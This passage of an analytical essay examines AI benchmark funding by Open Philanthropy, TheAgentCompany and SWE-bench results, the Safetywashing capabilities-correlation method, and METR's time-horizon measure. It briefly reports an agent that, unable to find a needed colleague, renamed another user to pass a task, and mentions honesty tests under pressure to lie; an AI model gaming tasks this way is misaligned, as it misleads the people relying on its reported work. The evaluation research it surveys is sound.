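| Stanford (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | Proposing machine-learning research | $880,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| Princeton (Arvind Narayanan) | AI research and development | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | Hacking | $800,000 | Good Ventures |
| Boston University (Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster) | Academic machine-learning research | $756,396 | Open Philanthropy |
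| UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | Software engineering | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon (Graham Neubig) | Web-based office work | $547,452 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | Data science | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney | Speeding up AI research | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |

About 41% of this money went to tests of hacking and other cyber skills, the kind of dangerous-capability test that Uesato had favoured in Cotra's survey. Another 28% went to tests of AI and machine-learning research, the kind most likely to speed up AI. Only about 20% went to tests of ordinary software, office and data work. Open Philanthropy also paid Narayanan, the sceptic who told Cotra what evidence would change his mind, to build a test.

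### The objection and the replies

In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 July 2024, defun (2024) objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software and is now called OpenHands. Their two grants totaled $1.59 million, about 6% of what Open Philanthropy spent on benchmarks under the request.

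The objection could have gone further. Narasimhan co-authored ReAct and Reflexion, two of the agent designs that Open Philanthropy had named as work it would not fund. The Center for Open Science grant also supports an agent developer. *Whether LLM agents can evaluate, replicate, and independently conduct the research process* (Jian Wu, 2024) lists the researchers involved, including Qingyun Wu of Pennsylvania State University, who helped create AutoGen, a popular framework for building agents.

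None of this broke Open Philanthropy's rules. Even companies could apply, and the funder excluded projects based on their aim, regardless of who ran them. Good applicants who had never built an agent would also have been hard to find, since producing fair baseline results takes some skill at building one.

Max Nadeau had addressed part of the objection months earlier, when he presented the request at Open Philanthropy's webinar. He expected grantees to put some work into a capable agent, but imagined that "the majority of the effort is spent on performing the measurement."

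Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to the post itself, arguing that a person can do both good and harmful work and that it can make sense to fund more of the good work. He saw reason for suspicion, because the grant might subsidise the harmful work and because a willingness to do such work might signal poor judgement that would affect the rest. But he thought this mattered most when a funder can't tell whether it got what it paid for, and that it is unusually easy to tell whether someone has built a good benchmark. He added that a grant might even draw a researcher's attention away from harmful projects.

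The point about checking is correct but answers only part of the objection. Open Philanthropy can inspect a finished benchmark, but it can't easily find out whether the grant freed up other money for developing agents, or what the team later did with the benchmark.

Cotton-Barratt wasn't enthusiastic about the grants either. The amounts seemed high to him at first sight, though normal for academic grants. A participant pointed out that Epoch AI was offering roughly $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark. But that was one salary, while a grant has to cover a whole team. Another participant thought the two grants would be worth the money if, a year later, ten more people were working on AI safety because of them, but probably not if only one was.

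There is a little evidence of such a shift. According to *Karthik Narasimhan*, a profile by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, Narasimhan now has a project in its trustworthy AI programme that will measure how reliable coding agents are and look for potential catastrophic failures. He might have taken this up without Open Philanthropy's grant.

### TheAgentCompany

Neubig's grant almost certainly paid for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a fictional software start-up. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy and lists Neubig as its last author. The benchmark's tasks also match the grant's description, which mentions software engineers, managers and accountants.

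Xu and colleagues give nearly the same reason for building the benchmark as Cotra gave for funding it. Some people expect AI to be able to do most human work within a couple of years, while others think language models can't really reason. The team attributes this disagreement partly to a lack of objective benchmarks.

To choose the jobs, the team estimated the value of each occupation's work by multiplying the number of Americans in it by their median salary. It then dropped occupations that need a lot of physical labour, such as nursing, and chose a software company as the setting because many of the remaining jobs exist there. Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent about 3,000 hours writing 175 tasks for agents, such as screening CVs, planning a team's work and settling a travel claim.

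The agent works with a browser, a terminal and copies of four ordinary office programs for code, files, project planning and chat. It can message simulated colleagues, language models playing characters such as a chief technology officer. Some tasks leave out information that the agent can get only by asking a colleague.

Each task has checkpoints worth points. The partial score is half the share of points the agent earns, plus 50 percentage points if it earns them all. An agent that earns two points out of four scores 25%, and one that earns all four scores 100%. This gives the smoother scale that Open Philanthropy asked for, while still rewarding agents mainly for finishing.

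The table gives the main results. OpenHands-Versa is a later version of OpenHands.

| Agent and model | Reported | Tasks completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-4o | December 2024 | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | December 2024 | 24.0% | 34.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | 26.3% | 36.4% |
| OpenHands-Versa, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | 30.9% | 40.2% |
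| OpenHands-Versa, Claude Sonnet 4 | June 2025 | 33.1% | 43.2% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | By September 2025 | 30.3% | 39.3% |

AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a web page that collects results, lists a higher, more recent score of 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. This is probably a partial score, because the 43.2% that the page lists for Claude Sonnet 4 is one. In the recent results above, the partial score is about ten points higher than the share of tasks completed, which would put DeepSeek's model at a little over 40% of tasks. The model dates from September 2025, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

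The most useful findings are about how agents fail. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. In one task, an agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Someone who cares about AI risk would want to know about this small act of cheating, which an exam like MMLU couldn't have revealed.

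Xu and colleagues hypothesize that agents are better at software partly because prominent benchmarks such as HumanEval and SWE-bench (a test of fixing bugs in real software) led developers to focus on it, and partly because there is a lot of public code to train on. If they are right about benchmarks, a popular benchmark of office work could lead developers to focus on office work.

### Whether the recipients improved their agents with the benchmarks

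TheAgentCompany's team ran an existing agent, OpenHands, and a rival, OWL, for its baseline results instead of building a new agent. This supports Nadeau's expectation that most of the effort would go into measurement. The choice of OpenHands did give Neubig's company some publicity. With GPT-4o, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks, while OWL, using GPT-4o and a second model, completed 4%. But the team also reported OpenHands's failures, including its inability to close a welcome message that blocked the file-sharing site.

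Six months later, Neubig and others used the benchmark to develop a better agent. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenHands-Versa, which adds web search, support for more file types and a browser that shows the agent screenshots rather than only text. Neubig and another member of the team worked at All Hands AI, and the researchers released the agent for anyone to use. This is what defun feared, although the work appeared in a different paper, and nothing in that paper suggests that Open Philanthropy paid for it.

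The results on three benchmarks give some idea of how much TheAgentCompany helped. All of these figures use Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Benchmark | OpenHands | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | 26.3% | 30.9% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 31.7% | 31.3% |

The gain on TheAgentCompany was eight more tasks out of 175. If the two runs were independent, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about nine points. The large gain was on GAIA, a 2023 test of general assistants that did not come from the request. Soni and colleagues could have justified nearly all the same improvements with GAIA alone. The choice of model also mattered more than the redesign. In the original tests, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same agent raised its score on TheAgentCompany by more than 15 points.

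TheAgentCompany is also slow to run. Testing OpenHands-Versa on the full benchmark took about 54 hours, compared with 24 for GAIA and 12 for SWE-bench Multimodal. This makes TheAgentCompany less useful to a developer who wants to try many small changes.

Narasimhan's part of the programme produced SWE-bench Multimodal. In *SWE-bench Multimodal*, Yang, Jimenez, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) thank Open Philanthropy for funding. Their benchmark has about 600 bugs from 17 JavaScript projects, each involving an image, such as a screenshot of a badly drawn map. They estimated that a developer would need at least an hour for 44% of the tasks, but more than four hours for only 6%.

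The benchmark showed that scores on the original SWE-bench were misleading. The best scores on the most widely used version of that test had risen from 3% to 43% in a year, but the test used only software written in Python. Several leading agents depended so heavily on Python that they couldn't work on JavaScript at all. One of them, Agentless, solved nothing until the team spent 15 hours writing a new component for it. The best agent solved only about 12% of the new benchmark's tasks.

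Yang and colleagues did build two new agents, both variants of SWE-agent, an earlier agent from the same group. One was adapted to JavaScript, and the other could view web pages and images. Neither beat the original SWE-agent's best score of 12.2%. The image-viewing variant matched it, and the JavaScript variant reached 12.0%. The team also advised other developers to give the model good tools instead of a fixed procedure, and this advice may have helped them more than the variants did.

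By June 2025 the best published score in Soni and colleagues' comparison was 34.4%, nearly three times the earlier score. Much of that rise probably didn't require anyone to target the benchmark, because the standard version of OpenHands, built for general software engineering, scored 31.7% with a newer model.

*SWE-smith* (2025), by some of the same researchers, including Yang and Jimenez, is better evidence for the objection. Its purpose was to train better agents, and the researchers thank both Open Philanthropy and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in the acknowledgements. They had a language model introduce bugs into working software, which turns each bug into a repair task with little human effort. They made 50,000 training tasks from 128 projects this way, then trained an open model that solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the original test.

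The acknowledgement doesn't identify the grant. If the money came from the 2023 request, Open Philanthropy paid for the kind of project that the request excluded. If it came from elsewhere, the case still shows that a group that can make test tasks can easily make training tasks. UC Berkeley's grant raises the same concern, since Sen's Repository2Environment framework turns software projects into environments for coding agents. According to *SWE-smith*, Sen and others later released R2E-Gym, which includes about 4,600 training tasks and improved open models' performance on SWE-bench. It isn't clear whether the Berkeley grant supported R2E-Gym.

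Developers have reported scores on at least one of the new benchmarks. OpenHands (2026) publishes an index that ranks models on five kinds of work and uses SWE-bench Multimodal for one of them. Michelini and Neubig write in *The OpenHands Index* that the index covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and helps users pick a model. A public ranking can increase rivalry between those companies. But Neubig's company, OpenHands, did not include TheAgentCompany, the benchmark his grant paid for, among the index's five.

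Defun was therefore right about who received the money, and right to worry that the recipients would use the benchmarks to build agents. The measured gains were small, and other tests would have supported most of the same work. The training sets could matter more, mainly to universities and small companies that can't afford to buy tasks, but the sets' connection to the 2023 request is uncertain.

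### A comparison with Epoch AI

Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch AI, where the problem was who owned the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the questions.

In January 2025, Epoch said in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote in an online comment that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership earlier, and that Epoch had been wrong not to negotiate harder for transparency. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models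 on the problems.

Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have used the problems to find its models' weaknesses and compare training methods, which its rivals could not do. Neubig's conflict of interest was easier to deal with because his connection to OpenHands was public and anyone could download TheAgentCompany and test another agent on it.

Three months after the statement, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. They said they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to make it possible to automate the whole economy. Barnett had earlier written the public forecasting question about scores on MATH.

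Mechanize is a clearer case of people moving from measurement to capability work than the university grants are, since Narasimhan was building agents before Open Philanthropy funded him. Mechanize's founders might have started a similar company without working at Epoch, though their years there gave them relevant knowledge and a reputation. A rule against funding anyone already building agents would have excluded Narasimhan but not Epoch, where the future founders of Mechanize were studying trends in AI.

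## Whether a safety benchmark can avoid rewarding general capability

Safety researchers who don't want to give developers a new target could build only tests of safety, such as tests of honesty or resistance to misuse. That would work if making a model safer were what raised its score, but a test with "truthful" or "ethics" in its name may still reward whichever model knows the most.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common it is for safety benchmarks to reward general capability. Hendrycks, the paper's last author, contributed the idea. Safetywashing means presenting a capability improvement as safety progress. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a truthfulness test, and announce that its models are getting safer.

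### How to calculate a capabilities correlation

The method has five steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, including MMLU and MATH.
2. Rescale each test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would count for more.
3. Reduce each model's 12 scores to one capability score by principal component analysis.
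4. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares the order in which they rank the models. It is 100% if the orders are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Principal component analysis treats each model as a point, with one coordinate for each of the 12 tests. It finds the straight line through the middle of the points along which they are most spread out, and a model's position along that line is its capability score. The line captured 70.8% of the variance among the chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. If the tests had been unrelated, the line would probably have captured less than a quarter of the variance.

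Here is an example with five invented models, two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | −1.99 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 25 | −0.70 | 45 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 1.09 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 70 | 55 | 1.99 | 70 | 65 |

With two positively correlated tests, the analysis always weights them equally, so the capability score is the sum of the two rescaled scores divided by √2. Model D is 0.707 standard deviations above average in knowledge and 0.839 above in maths, so its capability score is (0.707 + 0.839)/√2, or 1.09. The line captures about 97% of the variance.

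If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. The truthfulness test ranks the models in order of capability except that B and C are swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For jailbreak resistance, Σ*d*² is 18 and the correlation is 10%.

### What the study found

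Ren and colleagues tested about 20 safety benchmarks in the main text and about a dozen more in an appendix. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally right | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
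| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Coping with altered wording | 45.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| HarmBench (GCG attack) | Resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

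For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

One of those was ETHICS, the test of moral judgement that led Hendrycks to MMLU. GPQA is another awkward case, because its builders hoped it would support research on how people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do, but developers mostly use it to show how well their models answer science questions.

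A benchmark's subject doesn't determine how closely its scores track general capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability. In the other kind, the passage contains the answer, and the correlation was 76.8%. BBQ's builders included the second kind only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on it as a safety result.

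The scoring rule also affects whether a benchmark rewards general capability. Suppose one model is 50% sure of every answer and is right half the time, while another is 90% sure and right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, which scores better because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error compares confidence only with the share of answers that were right, and it is zero for both. Across chat models, the correlation with MMLU accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS calibration error.

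Ren and colleagues recommend that builders report the capabilities correlation of every new safety benchmark and look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability. They ask developers not to claim that a model is safer unless its safety has improved relative to its capabilities. They also want builders to design tests that separate safety from capability, because people ignore instructions about how to use a benchmark. Early tests of whether image classifiers could cope with corrupted pictures adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped making this adjustment.

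RMS calibration error suggests that a benchmark could separate safety from general capability by comparing a model's answers with its own beliefs, not only with an answer key. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) later applied this idea to honesty by establishing what a model believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

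Researchers have since raised scores on MASK without building a larger model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it answers. The best raised one model's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. A safety benchmark should encourage this kind of work, and the result shows that at least some tests can reward something other than general capability.

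### What a high correlation does not show

The correlation is calculated across different models, which vary mainly in their size, training data and developer. It shows how a safety score tends to change as models become more capable, but not whether efforts to raise that score would also raise capability. For example, training a model on a list of common misconceptions and their corrections could raise its TruthfulQA score but would do very little for its mathematical ability. Finding out whether such a method also raises capability would take the two-step test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

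MATH is a good reason for caution about using correlation with general capability to judge how much a benchmark speeds up AI. Its correlation with the capability score was only 61.5% among chat models, well below that of ETHICS, even though MATH was one of the 12 tests that made up the score. By that measure, ETHICS would be the more worrying of the two, but developers used MATH to build better reasoning models.

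A rank correlation also leaves out how far apart the scores are. Suppose the five invented models had scored 48, 50, 49, 51 and 52 on the truthfulness test. The correlation would still be 90%, but the most capable model would score only four points higher than the least capable. A developer who wanted a score of 80 would need to do something other than build a more capable model. Ren and colleagues mention "slope" as well as correlation in a diagram of their method. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced the study, the blogger nostalgebraist complained that the paper never defined slope.

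Ren and colleagues could reply that if a safety benchmark correlated with capability becomes popular, developers will usually raise their scores by making more capable models, because that is easier, whatever the benchmark's builders wanted. This is probably true, but those developers were going to make more capable models anyway, and they already had dozens of capability tests to aim at. TruthfulQA may therefore give them undeserved credit for safety without speeding them up much.

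The misplaced credit could still speed up AI through grant funding. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. If a funder believes them, money meant for safety pays for capability research.

The correlation is more useful for deciding what to work on. If a test measures a safety property and scores rise with capability, the problem will probably shrink as developers build better models, and safety researchers can spend their time on something else. A negative correlation, like the one for sycophancy, suggests the problem will get worse unless somebody works on it.

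### What a low correlation does not show

A low correlation with general capability doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, because a test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality.

Many safety benchmarks have other weaknesses that would not appear in a capabilities correlation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that were already well understood, 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 68% used single exchanges with a model instead of longer interactions. A pass rate counts a rude reply and instructions for making a weapon as equal failures. Halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm to its users.

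*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses nine of the safety benchmarks that correlate weakly with general capability, and reports that many of them also barely correlate with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. This could mean that some of them don't measure safety. But they may measure different kinds of safety, since a model can be fair to job applicants and still flatter its users. In that case, no single one of them can show that a model is safe in general.

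Filtering by correlation can even lead researchers to choose a bad scoring rule. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a 71% correlation with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe, had a correlation of only 16%. Someone looking for a low correlation would therefore choose specificity, even though a model that labelled every record safe would get a perfect score.

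R-Judge's official score has the opposite flaw. A program that labeled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

A model can also score as safe because it is less capable. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for being safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest score on GPQA. It may have refused more often than the others, or just been worse at the tasks.

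### Whether the results hold for newer models

Ren and colleagues used open models from 2024 and earlier, and eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, one time in 20. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the real margin is wider. Chance could explain the correlations in the middle of the table, but not the very high ones.

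Wang and colleagues show that a small set of models can be misleading. The correlation between specificity on R-Judge and MMLU was 85% across their first nine models but fell to 16% once they had 20.

The nearest thing to a replication broadly supports Ren and colleagues. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped four that no longer separated the models and four with formatting problems, and analysed the remaining 48. They compared how models ranked on tests with different labels instead of calculating a single capability score. Rankings on tests of ethics and bias, among others, tracked rankings on capability tests more closely than they tracked one another. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of privacy and unsafe behaviour.

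Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other tests of bias. This matters because BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model. The main findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

But they also report that the similarity between two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether an AI model graded the answers than by whether the benchmarks were supposed to measure the same thing. A safety test might therefore correlate weakly with capability tests partly because of its format.

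The relationship can also change as developers change how they train models. On HarmBench's GCG attack, the correlation was −61.5% for base models but only −28.4% for chat models. Chat models have usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, which may explain the difference. A correlation reported at release may therefore be out of date a year or two later and need measuring again.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

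WMDP uses questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. Ren and colleagues count each right answer against the model, so the biology part has a correlation of −87.5% with general capability. If right answers counted in the model's favor, the same questions and models would give a correlation of +87.5%, almost as high as QuALITY's.

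Reversing the score makes safetywashing harder, since a company can't present a larger model's worse result as progress. It also gives researchers a way to test methods that remove hazardous knowledge while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact. But a developer could still use the questions to make a model better at biology.

Tests of whether a model can do something dangerous track capability by design, because a model that can't is safer in that respect than one that can. Yu and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which may be more dangerous than the much weaker GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon. A refusal test would miss this if GPT-5 refused nearly every harmful request and GPT-2 refused none.

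A researcher who built only tests with low correlations to general capability would therefore give up much of the information that Cotra wanted. That restriction would probably have ruled out the hacking benchmarks that Open Philanthropy paid for.

Tests of dangerous capabilities also differ in how likely they are to speed up AI progress, and the correlation doesn't measure that difference. Few customers will pay for a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a test of that knowledge gives developers little reason to aim for a high score. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary software engineering, which customers pay a lot for, so a good test of hacking agents is more likely to help someone build a better product.

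## What safety organisations gained in credibility, and whether results changed decisions

A benchmark can also do good by giving its makers credibility. If every large AI company reports scores on a test, the people who built it become known to researchers, executives and officials who might otherwise ignore someone worried about an AI catastrophe. They can use that credibility to argue for safety, for instance by advising a company or commenting on a draft law. If this works, a benchmark that speeds up AI slightly could still be worth building.

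The argument combines three benefits that need different evidence. Reputation means people recognise the makers and take them seriously. Access means companies or governments let them test models, read internal data or give advice in private. Influence on rules means a law or company policy turns out differently because of them. Reputation and access reduce risk only if they eventually lead somebody to make a different decision.

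The benchmark must also have changed the outcome. Suppose a researcher would have a 60% chance of getting an advisory post without a famous benchmark and a 70% chance with one. On average, the benchmark then accounts for a tenth of any good such a post does.

### Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks's career fits the argument. In May 2023 his center published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it. Later that year he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's new company, xAI. By then MMLU was nearly three years old and every large developer was using it.

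However, the best evidence suggests that Hendrycks got the xAI post for reasons other than MMLU. According to TIME's profile of him, he emailed a senior xAI employee, Igor Babuschkin, to ask how the company would approach safety, and his recruitment followed. Hendrycks credits his graduate research on safety for helping him get the post, and he didn't meet Musk until late in the process. MMLU dates from his graduate years, and Babuschkin very probably knew of it, but Hendrycks doesn't name it as a reason.

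His biography for a Singapore government conference, SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, lists MMLU and MATH among his contributions, so whoever wrote it probably thought the benchmarks would interest officials. But it lists GELU first, and it doesn't show that the organisers invited him because of a benchmark.

The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to rely on MMLU either. Its research page goes back to a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and includes his ethics test from August 2020, but leaves out MMLU, MATH and APPS. The page does include tests of general ability, such as Humanity's Last Exam and a 2025 test of how much remote work AI can automate.

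The most suggestive evidence involves Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, who co-authored WMDP in March 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Two months later, he, Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which advises governments to deter one another from dangerous AI projects and keep weapons-related AI away from rogue actors. Building benchmarks together may well have led to that collaboration. However, the strategy also recommends using AI to strengthen a country's economy and military, so any prestige gained from the benchmarks was not used only to promote caution.

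It is harder to find a decision that xAI made differently because of Hendrycks. He raised the danger of competitive pressure at his first meeting with Musk, who agreed that "we should not try to win the extinction race." His center's newsletter had warned that Musk's entry would make competition worse, and Hendrycks stood by the warning after he joined xAI, where he takes a salary of $1 a year and holds no equity. The best-documented product of his conversations with Musk is Humanity's Last Exam, another capability benchmark.

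### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is a better test of the argument because its reputation depends much more on one measure. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give five. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate:

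*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is five hours and *k* is 0.86, the model succeeds on about 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is about one hour.

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same curve, so an error at one end affects both. If a model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

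### How far the measure has spread

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and within a year it had reached all three audiences in the credibility argument. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence with the support of many governments. The UK AI Security Institute has published its own estimate of how fast METR's 80% horizon is doubling. Anthropic used the trend in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* to suggest that in 2027 AI systems might manage tasks that take a person weeks.

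Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be "hanging on the latest update to one graph." The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* quoted Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, who called METR's evaluations "hugely influential" well beyond Silicon Valley. This is a lot of public attention for an organisation that had about 30 employees at the time.

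But the same article reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have "fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores." In 2023, a commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* had worried that companies would compete to do best on ARC Evals's tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. A member of the team replied that the team had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR later gave each model its own time horizon, which made the chart much easier to understand but also gave companies a score to compete on.

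The Indian Express article goes further, saying companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope of keeping the curve rising. This probably exaggerates the chart's role, since companies were already investing huge sums before METR published it.

### What METR says about the limits

METR has been unusually frank about the weaknesses of its best-known product, the time-horizon measure. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the measure's main creators complained that many people overstate its precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the creator had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

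The note also corrects several misreadings. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for five hours. It also doesn't mean that a company can hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work needs a success rate of at least 98%. Horizons also vary between fields, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. The author still stands by the long-run trend, which matters more than any one model's score and is easier to estimate.

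METR is running out of tasks as well. In March it had about 230, none longer than 30 hours. Human times for the longest tasks are often estimates because few people have completed them. Even the measured times are probably too long, according to the FAQ on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because people who attempt a task know less about its background than someone who does that job every day.

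Outside researchers have found other problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart therefore measures progress poorly, but this doesn't show that progress is slower than it looks. If the later increase is harder and takes no longer, progress has sped up.

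Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's measure is so unrealistic, and its sample of human testers so small and biased, that people can learn "almost nothing" from it about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong, because the measure has tracked rapid improvement across several orders of magnitude, but he is right that it became more influential than its precision justified. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

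METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant capabilities as also "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

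According to the January note, a graded test has to be more realistic than the environments AI companies train on to avoid overstating real-world ability. The risk is that such a test would also make an excellent training environment. METR has gained its reputation while keeping about 85% of its tasks private, which protects the tasks but doesn't reduce rivalry over the scores.

### Access to companies

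Some of METR's impressive access came before its time-horizon chart. As ARC Evals, it had already tested GPT-4 and Claude by 2023. Christiano, who had backed the team, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. This suggests that the evaluators' technical reputation and connections mattered before the public had heard of time horizons.

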